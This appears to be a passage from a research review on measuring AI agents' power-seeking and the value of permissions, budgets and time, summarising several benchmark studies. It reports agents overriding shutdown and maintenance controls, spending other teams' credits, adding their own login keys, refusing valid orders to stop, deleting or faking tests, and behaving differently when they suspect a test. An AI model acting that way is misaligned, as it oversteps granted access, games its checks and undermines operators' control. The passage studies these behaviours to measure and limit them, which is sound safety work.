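The reward for taking the shortcut in variant H is uncertain, because the shortcut may not always count as finishing the job. The models finished only 12.0% of the jobs in this variant, though they took the shortcut more often than that. The scoring program requires the agent to save its progress with approved tools for the training run and to make an approved handover for the support tickets. An agent that disabled the shutdown controls might save the training run and still get no credit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't test agents that always take the shortcut, so the shortcut's return on each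 job is unknown.

They also point out that variant H combines the obstacle with the means of getting around it. For example, Kimi K2.6 edited a status file so that the official route no longer registered as blocked. Variant A had no such obstacle to remove. Some of the 15.7 points may therefore reflect a new opportunity as well as a greater need.

The run records suggest that the models used the shortcuts to finish their jobs. Three language models reviewed all 86 cases, and their review supported 83 as real shortcuts aimed at the job. One of the reviewers, Kimi K2.6, was also among the ten tested models. In 74 of the 83 cases, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the rules before breaking or bending them. In two of the other three cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only read a file, and the detector mistook its command for an attempt to change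 one. Opening a document doesn't prove that a model understood it, and no human has validated the reviewers' classifications.

### Useful and useless shortcuts

Variants F and G come closest to isolating the payoff. In both, the rules permit the shortcut and the official route is open, but the shortcut helps with the job only in F. Models took the shortcut in 17 runs of F and 1 run of G, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. Models that took it out of habit would have done so about equally often in both variants. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that the shortcut's usefulness influences the models' behaviour when permission stays the same.

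This comparison has only two settings, useful and useless, and nobody measured how useful the shortcut was in F. Since the official route also worked there, the shortcut probably saved some effort but added little to the chance of finishing. Because the size of the advantage is unknown, the 7.6-point drop could reflect a weak response to a large advantage or a strong response to a small one.

The other comparisons change the rules or the wording of the task. Permitting the shortcut raised the rate by 6.2 points and making the rules vague raised it by 4.8, although neither change makes the shortcut better at finishing the job. Emphasising that success was critical made no difference, and adding existential stakes lowered the rate by half a point. No variant both permits the shortcut and blocks the official route, so we can't tell how much of the restraint in variant H came from the prohibition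 and how much from models failing to find the shortcut.

### Same jobs, different models

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases, or 66.3%. They took the shortcut in 17.3% and 16.7% of their runs, respectively, while the other eight models averaged 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. All ten models had the same jobs, tools and rules, and could gain the same from the shortcut, so the difference lies in the models. Its size is uncertain because the test covered only seven jobs and ten models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate it at 14.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 28.4 when they allow for the choice of both jobs and models.

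The cases also cluster by job, with 73 of them in the cloud-computing, rollout and machine-retirement jobs. This could mean that those three jobs reward power more, but it could equally mean that their shortcuts are easier to find.

A follow-up test shows how hard it is to infer the payoff of a shortcut from how often models take it. The researchers reran the two Gemini models on these three jobs with the official route blocked, then tried three ways of discouraging the shortcut.

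| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant H repeated | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 13 of 18 |
| General reminder to report obstacles | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 18 |
| Specific rule in the prompt | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 18 |
| Reporting the obstacle counts as finishing | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 18 |

The reminder and the specific rule don't change the payoff, since an agent still can't finish without the shortcut. The last condition removes the payoff, because an agent can now finish by trying the official route and filing a report. The rate fell from 13 to 4 under all three conditions, so a developer who saw only the fall could not tell whether the job had stopped rewarding power or the models had become more obedient. Some runs also suggest that removing the payoff isn't always enough. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro overrode the maintenance controls, completed the rollout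 and also filed the report.

All these jobs are short, and no real person loses credits or waits for a server. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The researchers found clear signs of suspicion in 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, and the model took the shortcut in only one of those. But searching transcripts can't detect suspicion that a model never expresses.

### Access beyond the minimum

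In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measured something closer to excess power. They had seven language models work as administrators of a simulated Linux computer. For each task, they defined the minimum resources and permissions an agent needs, and counted going beyond that minimum as power-seeking. Using administrator rights for a task that requires them is within the minimum. But an agent asked to set up secure remote login exceeds it by also adding its own key to the administrator's account, because the key would let the agent back in later.

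Each run had ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The agent could see the names of all ten tasks from the start and received its test results as it worked. Every model completed ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the commands and stated reasoning for each task and looked for five kinds of power-seeking: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, unauthorised changes to the environment and concealment. It flagged 51 tasks. Two human reviewers checked all 51 and confirmed 40. They also checked 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had not flagged and found no power-seeking in them.

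Azarm and colleagues used these checks to correct each model's rate with the formula

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of tasks that the judge flagged, q₀ is the share of harmless tasks that it correctly passed, and q₁ is the share of real cases that it caught. They estimated q₀ at 0.996 and q₁ at 1. If the judge flags 6% of a model's tasks, for example, the corrected rate is 0.056/0.996, or about 5.6%.

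| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Average score for resisting an order to stop (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

The correction depends on the judge having missed nothing in the 2,749 tasks it passed. Reviewers found no cases in a sample of 51 of these tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as 5.7% (at 95% confidence), which would mean more than 150 missed cases, compared with 40 confirmed ones. The reviewers then looked at more unflagged tasks and still found nothing, but Azarm and colleagues don't report how many they checked. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts with explicit instructions to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. The judge can therefore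 detect blatant power-seeking, but finding one unnecessary permission among dozens of legitimate commands is harder.

### What the SysAdmin rates include

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, perhaps largely because it was confused. It often finished its assigned task and then started another, guessing what the work involved from a name in the queue. In one run it invented a data-processing job, installed two programs for it and wrote a script. The judge counted this as an unauthorised change to the environment. Azarm and colleagues think hallucination explains some of these cases, and say Gemini's score would have been lower if they had counted hallucination separately.

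But the rates leave out the models' most common way of avoiding interruption, which was refusing orders to stop. During some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the agent a security alert, with the correct authentication code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of its runs. The researchers scored these refusals as resistance to goal modification, separately from power-seeking. If freedom from interruption is a form of power, a model that ignores a valid order to stop keeps more power than it should.

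The models may have refused because they doubted the alerts were real, though, so the refusals are not clear evidence that they wanted to keep running. The alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, because the researchers could not send Claude models a system message in the middle of a conversation. Claude suspected that an attacker had copied the code from the system prompt. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message, which the test had no way to provide. Some suspicion is reasonable, because an administrator who shut down a server whenever a message contained a password would be easy to fool.

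### Threats and long attempts

In the four conditions, the prompt included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither. Before correction, the judge flagged 2.00% of tasks with neither addition, 1.00% with the threat alone, 2.14% with the warning alone and 2.14% with both. Overall, it flagged 22 of 1,400 tasks with the threat and 29 of 1,400 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

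The threat makes passing tests more valuable, but it makes power more valuable only if power helps the agent pass. Extra login keys and hidden scripts mostly don't help. So even an agent that always sought power when it was useful might not have sought more because of the threat. Claude Opus 4.6 responded more usefully, often checking its pass rate and, when the rate was below 70%, going back to repair tasks it had failed. The judge counted this as self-preservation, although Claude stated its reason openly and was completing work the researchers had assigned.

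The judge flagged power-seeking more often in longer attempts, with a rate of 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues use the number of turns as a proxy for difficulty, and the relationship remained when they compared attempts at the same task. In their statistical model, each additional turn multiplied the odds of power-seeking by about 1.2.

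Difficulty is only one possible explanation, because longer attempts also give the agent more opportunities. If the short attempts averaged four turns and the long ones 18, the rate per turn was about 0.25% in the first group and 0.48% in the second, so the nearly ninefold difference per attempt becomes about a twofold difference per turn. The behavior may also lengthen the attempt, since a model that invents a second task after finishing the first will use more turns. The relationship was statistically significant within Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, but not within Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini or Grok 4 Fast.

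### A low rate is not a low payoff

Azarm and colleagues chose tasks in which power would be "instrumentally advantageous but not strictly necessary". They also describe power as orthogonal to the goal. These descriptions conflict, because the gain from power is positive if power helps an agent complete its tasks more often or more quickly, but zero if power is orthogonal to the goal. Nobody measured the advantage on any of the tasks, so the benchmark results don't show which description is right.

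Their examples suggest that extra power often doesn't help an agent complete its task. Adding a personal key doesn't help an agent configure remote login, and recording other administrators' commands doesn't help it stop a runaway program. The agents also had root permissions, which give almost complete control of a Linux machine, so they had little more access to gain. Any agent that seeks power only when it helps should therefore show a low rate of power-seeking on such tasks.

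The low rate also doesn't establish that the gain was zero. The tasks could strongly reward gaining power while the models hold back, as most models did when *Instrumental Choices* blocked the official route. Or the models may never have noticed the advantage, or may have given up too soon to use it. Grok 4 Fast, the only model with a corrected rate of zero, typically tried a hard task for four or five turns and moved on, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition.

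These tasks may have rewarded cheating much more than acquiring power. Many of the agents were failing, so they could gain by cheating, and an agent with full control of the machine needs no further access to delete a test. GPT-5 mini completed between 20% and 38% of its tasks, depending on the condition. It sometimes read the tests and fabricated the results they checked for, once by writing a fake database program that returned the expected answers. GPT-5.2 deleted the test script after struggling for 15 turns to configure a server.

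### Does reinforcement learning raise the rate?

A model's propensity to gain power comes partly from its training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, so one might expect it to increase that propensity. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026) using OLMo-3, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training.

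After learning to predict text, the 7-billion-parameter model went through three more stages of training. It first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of answers in which one was preferable to the other. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trained it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

The test was InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025. It has 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking computers, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. The model has no tools and only describes what it would do. Some scenarios encourage the behaviour being tested. In one, an AI system is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt asks whether it would consider "indirect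 or subtle approaches". GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

| Stage of training | Scenarios with instrumental behaviour (of 76) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
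| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

A good summary of these results is that preference training raised the rate and reinforcement learning eventually lowered it. Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline, but most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, when the model learned from preferences. Over the first 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the rate stayed between 34% and 41% except for a peak at step 200, which was only six scenarios above the starting level. The later decline was much larger.

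Thirteen scenarios that produced instrumental behaviour after imitation no longer did so in the final model, while 3 others newly did. The paper gives two slightly different sets of p-values for the drop in scores, all 0.03 or lower. In the larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues tested only those two points, so it is unknown whether the larger model's rate also rose in between.

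The levels depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o 68.75% of the time on average and only 55.3% at step 200, which is hardly better than chance. Agreement reached 88.2% for the final model, but two judges that both flag very few answers will agree most of the time anyway. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. OLMo-3's "Think" models reason before they answer, so if the later versions reasoned for longer, the limit may have cut off more of their responses before they reached a plan.

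The training rewards matter more for judging whether gaining power helps. A correct proof or a working program earns the reward, and acquiring money or avoiding shutdown does little to produce either. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such narrow rewards may limit the incentive for broad instrumental strategies. If so, their result applies to reinforcement learning on tasks where power helps little. Training on long business tasks, where more capital or wider access would improve the results, could have the opposite effect. The study can't distinguish these cases because nobody measured how much power helps on the training tasks.

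A related test on the same model family also found no increase. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had worked with OpenAI on a way to detect reward-seeking, in which a model learns to pursue whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task. The method teaches a model that its grader rewards one behaviour while another authority, such as its users, wants a different one, and then checks which behaviour the model favours. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning and could not replicate the earlier work's shift towards the grader.

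In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, set out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in one environment gets less practice as others are added, while a general strategy can be rewarded in all of them. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can similarly make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Gaining power can also work across many environments, but variety would favour it only if power led to reward in enough of them.

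## Can these measures be applied to real agentic work?

Suppose a company's billing service starts charging some customers twice. The company gives a language-model agent two hours and $20 of computing to fix the fault, and an ordinary user account on the server, where it can run shell commands. The agent might do better with administrator rights, a bigger budget, more time or a team of other agents, and a useful measure would quantify how much better.

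### What each measure needs

Calculating POWER requires a model of how the server responds to every command. One megabyte of memory holds about 8 million bits, so it has about 2^8,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Nobody could list these states, let alone find the best policy for many goals. The goals are easier to supply, because the company could use its list of past repair jobs.

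Suboptimal POWER needs no such model because it is based on what the agent would actually do. The company could save a copy of the server, restore it 200 times and give the agent a different job each time. It could then repeat the runs with the agent given administrator rights. The difference in average success would be an estimate of how much those rights increase this agent's power across the company's usual jobs.

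Estimating effective empowerment requires only records of the agent's behaviour. Song and colleagues used 1,600 recorded attempts for one grid game and 800 for the Tower of Hanoi, and their estimates stabilised with about half the data. On WebArena, training the estimator added only about 5% to the resources needed to collect the records. A two-hour repair may need more data than a short game, but a company with many such jobs could probably collect it. The result would measure how much the agent's commands affect what happens next, not whether more access would help fix the bills. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it could miss an agent that talks a colleague into handing over a password.

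AUP requires a do-nothing action. This is simple to provide in a shell, but while the agent waits, the deadline gets closer and other programs keep running. AUP also requires the best achievable return on every auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati use overseers' scores instead.

A power score like MACHIAVELLI's needs labels for the agent's actions. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, provide something similar for terminal work. They define a "sufficient-authority envelope" for each task, which is a set of permissions that is enough to complete it. For the billing fault, the envelope might include reading the service's logs and editing its code, but not opening the payroll files. They then score how far an agent exceeds the envelope. In a study of 400 tasks, training agents to lower this score reduced excess-authority events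 by 6.99 percentage points. The score measures power taken beyond what the task needs, so it can't show how much extra power would help.

| Measure | What it needs for the repair job | Can the company supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | A model of the whole system, a distribution of goals and the best policy for each | Only the goals |
| Suboptimal POWER | A saved copy of the server, a list of jobs and many test runs | Yes |
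| Effective empowerment | Hundreds or thousands of recorded attempts | Yes |
| AUP | The best return on each auxiliary goal and a do-nothing action | Only the do-nothing action |
| Game-style power score | A label for each action | Yes, with human checks |
| Gain from power | The best return with and without power-gaining actions | Not exactly, but test runs can give an estimate for one agent |

### Changing only the access

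The most direct approach is for a company to give the same model the same jobs with and without administrator rights, and compare how often it succeeds. The company can also vary computing power, money, time and the number of agents in the same way.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) offers a notation that makes clear what has to stay fixed. It writes the expected success rate as

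A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B),

where M is the model, π is the procedure it follows, D is the set of tasks, I is the information it can see, E is the environment, H is the harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) and B is the budget. If a researcher changes only B, or only the permissions in E, the change in A is the value of that resource to this particular combination of model, harness and tasks.

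Plotting success against several levels of a resource is more informative than comparing two levels. In a July note, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, treats ability as a curve of score against money, time or tokens spent. The curve's slope is the value of one more unit, much like the Lagrange multiplier in a constrained MDP, and its total rise is the value of the whole increase in the resource.

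Published studies have applied this design to one resource or a few at a time. A fuller version would vary all five resources on the same jobs and test them in combination, since administrator rights may be worth little to an agent with no time to use them.

It would also need a condition in which the agent has to obtain the access itself. Free access overstates the gain from power, because an agent normally has to spend time or money to get it, like the ten steps in the upgrade example. The company could therefore run three versions of the repair job:

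- The agent can't get administrator rights.
- The agent can request them, and approval takes 20 minutes.
- The agent has them from the start.

The closest estimate of the gain from power is the difference in success between the version that allows requests for the rights and the version that offers no way to get them.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the agent fixes the fault in 62 of 100 runs without administrator rights and in 70 of 100 runs with them. The difference is 8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is

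1.96 × √[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.30)/100] = 0.13,

or about 13 points. The true difference could therefore be anything from a loss of 5 points to an improvement of 21. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a margin of 4 points takes about 1,070 runs in each condition, or 2,140 in total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points, the company would need about 550 runs in each condition.

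Giving the agent many different jobs, each under both conditions, can reduce these numbers. Suppose the 100 runs in each condition are 100 different jobs. The agent completes 58 of them under both conditions, 12 only with administrator rights and 4 only without them. The success rates are still 70% and 62%, but the 58 jobs it completes both times and the 26 it never completes no longer add noise. The margin falls from 13 points to just under 8. Different jobs also make the result more general, since a thousand runs of the billing repair would show little about the company's other work.

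### What permissions are worth

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) varied permissions while keeping each agent and its tasks the same. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks. Every agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies. The full-access policy gave agents administrator rights, an open internet connection and files they could freely change. An intermediate policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest policy also limited the internet connection to an approved list of about 200 domains and made most of the file system read-only. The agents got no warning of these limits and saw ordinary error messages when they hit them.

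Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. With 267 runs per agent under each policy, the simple formula gives a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points, so the ranking of the agents is much less certain than the overall drop in success.

Davidovich and colleagues also checked which tasks were still possible. They found or wrote a permitted solution for 82 of the 89 tasks and concluded that the other seven had none. On the 82 solvable tasks, the average success rate was 72.5% with full access, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the strictest policy. Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 percentage points lost under the strictest policy.

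These figures measure the value of access to a real agent, which differs from the gain from power because the latter assumes perfect play. A perfect agent with enough time would solve 82 of the tasks under either policy, so it would lose at most the seven impossible ones, or 7.9 points. The tested agents lost up to 18.3 points because they often failed to find a permitted solution. Testing real agents can also understate the gain from power, since an agent that doesn't know how to use its administrator rights will appear to gain nothing from them.

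Most of the loss in success could be predicted before any agent ran, by checking whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, compared with a fall from 70.3% to 54.5% on the other 32 solvable tasks. A company could therefore replay known solutions to old repair jobs with the extra access removed, and reserve expensive test runs for the jobs where the solution fails.

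Success rates alone would miss part of the benefit. In 100 runs per condition on a task called compile-compcert, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded about 84% of the time under both policies, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high under the strictest one. On another task, the median cost rose by a similar factor and success fell from 90% to 29%. When a restriction blocked it, the agent usually built the missing tools from source code or found substitute data. With a tight budget, more of the runs on the first task would probably have failed under the strictest policy.

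The harness also affects the result. Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points in its maker's harness, Grok Build, and 13.9 points in OpenAI's Codex. The scoring program can distort the result too. On one database task, the original checker gave every agent zero under the strictest policy because it looked for a tool in a folder the agents could no longer change. When Davidovich and colleagues made the checker accept the tool elsewhere, the success rate rose to 80.6%.

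### What information and computing are worth

Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, measured the value of three resources to an agent that had failed a programming task. They saved the failed program and made eight copies of the situation, one for each way of giving or withholding extra computation, information and feedback. The computation was a written plan of up to 2,048 tokens. The information was usually a description of what the correct program must do, and the feedback was a report from running the failed program on some public tests. In every copy, the model then had one chance to revise the program.

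They defined the value of computation as

¼ × Σ [q(with computation) − q(without computation)],

where q is the average share of hidden tests that the revised program passes, and the sum covers the four combinations of the other two resources. They calculated the values of information and feedback in the same way. The method therefore doesn't assume that a resource is equally useful whatever else the agent has.

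The table gives some of these values in percentage points of tests passed. The single-function tasks require one short piece of code, while the repository tasks, like the billing repair, involve a fault in a large software project.

| Model | Computation, single functions | Retrieved code, repositories | Written description of the fix, repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
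| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 8.8 |

Extra planning helped weaker models but added almost nothing for the strongest. Code retrieved by an automatic search of the project helped none of the four models, while a good description of the fix helped all of them. A second model wrote that description while able to see the correct fix, so these results show how much such information would help, not what an agent could normally find by searching.

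Testing resources one at a time can miss the value they have in combination. The models gained nothing from knowing only where to change the code. Knowing only what the change had to do gave them between 17% and 57% of the full benefit, and they needed both pieces of information to get the rest. Likewise, an agent investigating the billing fault might gain nothing from access to the code until someone explains how the charges should work.

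Lyu and colleagues then asked four models which resource they wanted. Three requested feedback in 95–100% of cases, although feedback was worth at most 3.3 points on the single-function tasks. On those tasks, these three models gained significantly less from their own choices than they would have from random ones. Agents can therefore seek resources that help them less than others would. Feedback might be more useful to an agent that can revise its work repeatedly, which this experiment didn't allow.

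### What money, time and more attempts are worth

The value of a larger budget depends heavily on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash on two kinds of security work. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, its success rate was 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On investigations into recorded cyberattacks, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

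The contrast is suggestive, but the two comparisons cover different ranges of spending. The investigations might also have shown a large improvement between $0.80 and $2.10. The agents also didn't know their budgets, so they couldn't plan how to spend them. An agent that knows it has $20 for the billing repair might spend it better.

A task can reward extra resources even when a particular agent doesn't improve with them. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts, and no budget would have changed that. Running out of tokens also doesn't always mean that an agent needs more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but raising the limit substantially barely changed its success rate.

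Extra time and money usually help less as budgets grow. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of agents on real software vulnerabilities, raising the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes improved success substantially, and the next 30 minutes added less. Spending limits between $1 and $10 showed the same pattern. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks couldn't be completed without a large budget.

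According to The Decoder, AISI explains the differences between tasks by saying that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. The billing repair is probably closer to the coding tasks if the agent can replay old transactions and see whether the double charges disappear. If it has to wait for next month's complaints to learn whether the repair worked, extra computing may help much less.

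Evidence on the number of agents is less direct. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares one long session with many independent ones using Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one team makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, and each team submits its best, the larger team should win ten times out of eleven. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Single sessions kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but after a certain point they gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so starting new sessions was a better use of tokens than extending the old one. The calculation assumes that someone can pick out the best attempt, and it ignores any benefit from agents working together.

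### Harm that a success score misses

An agent can raise its success rate in ways that harm others. It might fix the billing fault by restarting a database that another department is using, or pay for extra computing with another team's credits, as some models did in *Instrumental Choices*. The experiment would record the benefit of access but not the damage.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models both the benefit and the risk of authority. An agent has a level of authority a from 0 to 4. It has almost no chance of completing a task that requires a higher level, and each action with outside effects carries an incident risk of p × a², where p is a constant. If a task requires only level 2, raising the agent's authority from 2 to 4 quadruples the risk from 4p to 16p with no benefit. The square is an assumption, but a company could estimate the real relationship by recording incidents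 at each level of access.

Applying these measures to real agentic work requires someone to inspect how the agent did a task as well as the result. In its June progress report, METR (2026) rates real incidents by "overreach", which includes acquiring or using resources the agent was not meant to have. Reporting overreach beside the success rate would show whether extra access helped the agent do its job or mainly let it cause problems for others.

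### Benefits that arrive weeks later

An agent that saves a database password during the billing repair may not need it until a later job. A two-hour test that ended before then would record no benefit from keeping it. Existing benchmarks rarely run long enough to detect such benefits. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1–$10 per task and last minutes or hours. In MirrorCode, where models rebuild whole programs, one attempt at one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

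Long tests are very expensive because the statistics require many runs. DeepSeek's attempts at Cybench cost about 42 cents each, so 2,140 of them would cost about $900. At $2,600 each, the same number would cost almost $5.6 million.

A cheaper option is to run a series of short jobs on one server. The company could let the agent keep its passwords, money and tools between jobs in one condition, and remove them after each job in the other. If the benefit of keeping them grows over the series, that would suggest that the work rewards accumulating power. But what happens in one job affects the next, so a series of 50 jobs counts as only one observation in the statistics.

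### Results that change with the model

The value of a resource can rise or fall as models improve. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the value of extra computation fell from 13.1 points for the weakest model to 0.7 for the strongest. But AISI found that newer models kept benefiting from larger budgets at levels where older models gained little.

Different amounts of compute probably explain much of this difference. Lyu and colleagues added one short plan before a single revision, and a strong model may not need that help. AISI let agents use far more compute, up to 100 million tokens in one experiment, and expected further improvement beyond that limit, especially for recent models. Task difficulty also matters. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that larger models gain more per token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models benefit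 more on easier ones.

A company therefore can't assume that one model's result applies to its successor. A new model may finish the billing repair without administrator rights, which would reduce their value, or find a use for them that the old model missed. The company would have to repeat the experiment when it changes the model, and the changes in Grok 4.5's results suggest that it should also repeat it when it changes the harness.

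### Agents that recognise the test

Comparing two conditions removes the effect of test awareness only if awareness changes both results equally. A model that suspects a test might decline to use administrator rights even when the company has granted them. It would then succeed equally often with and without the rights, making them appear worthless. The model is less likely to suspect a test if the jobs are real ones from the company's records and if ordinary error messages enforce the limits instead of the prompt announcing them.

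An evaluation can also reward power in ways its designers did not intend. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents sought outside access mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. If administrator rights let the agent read or change the tests for the billing repair, its score could rise while customers continued to pay twice. The company should therefore run the final tests on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach in any condition, and check a sample of the successful repairs by hand.
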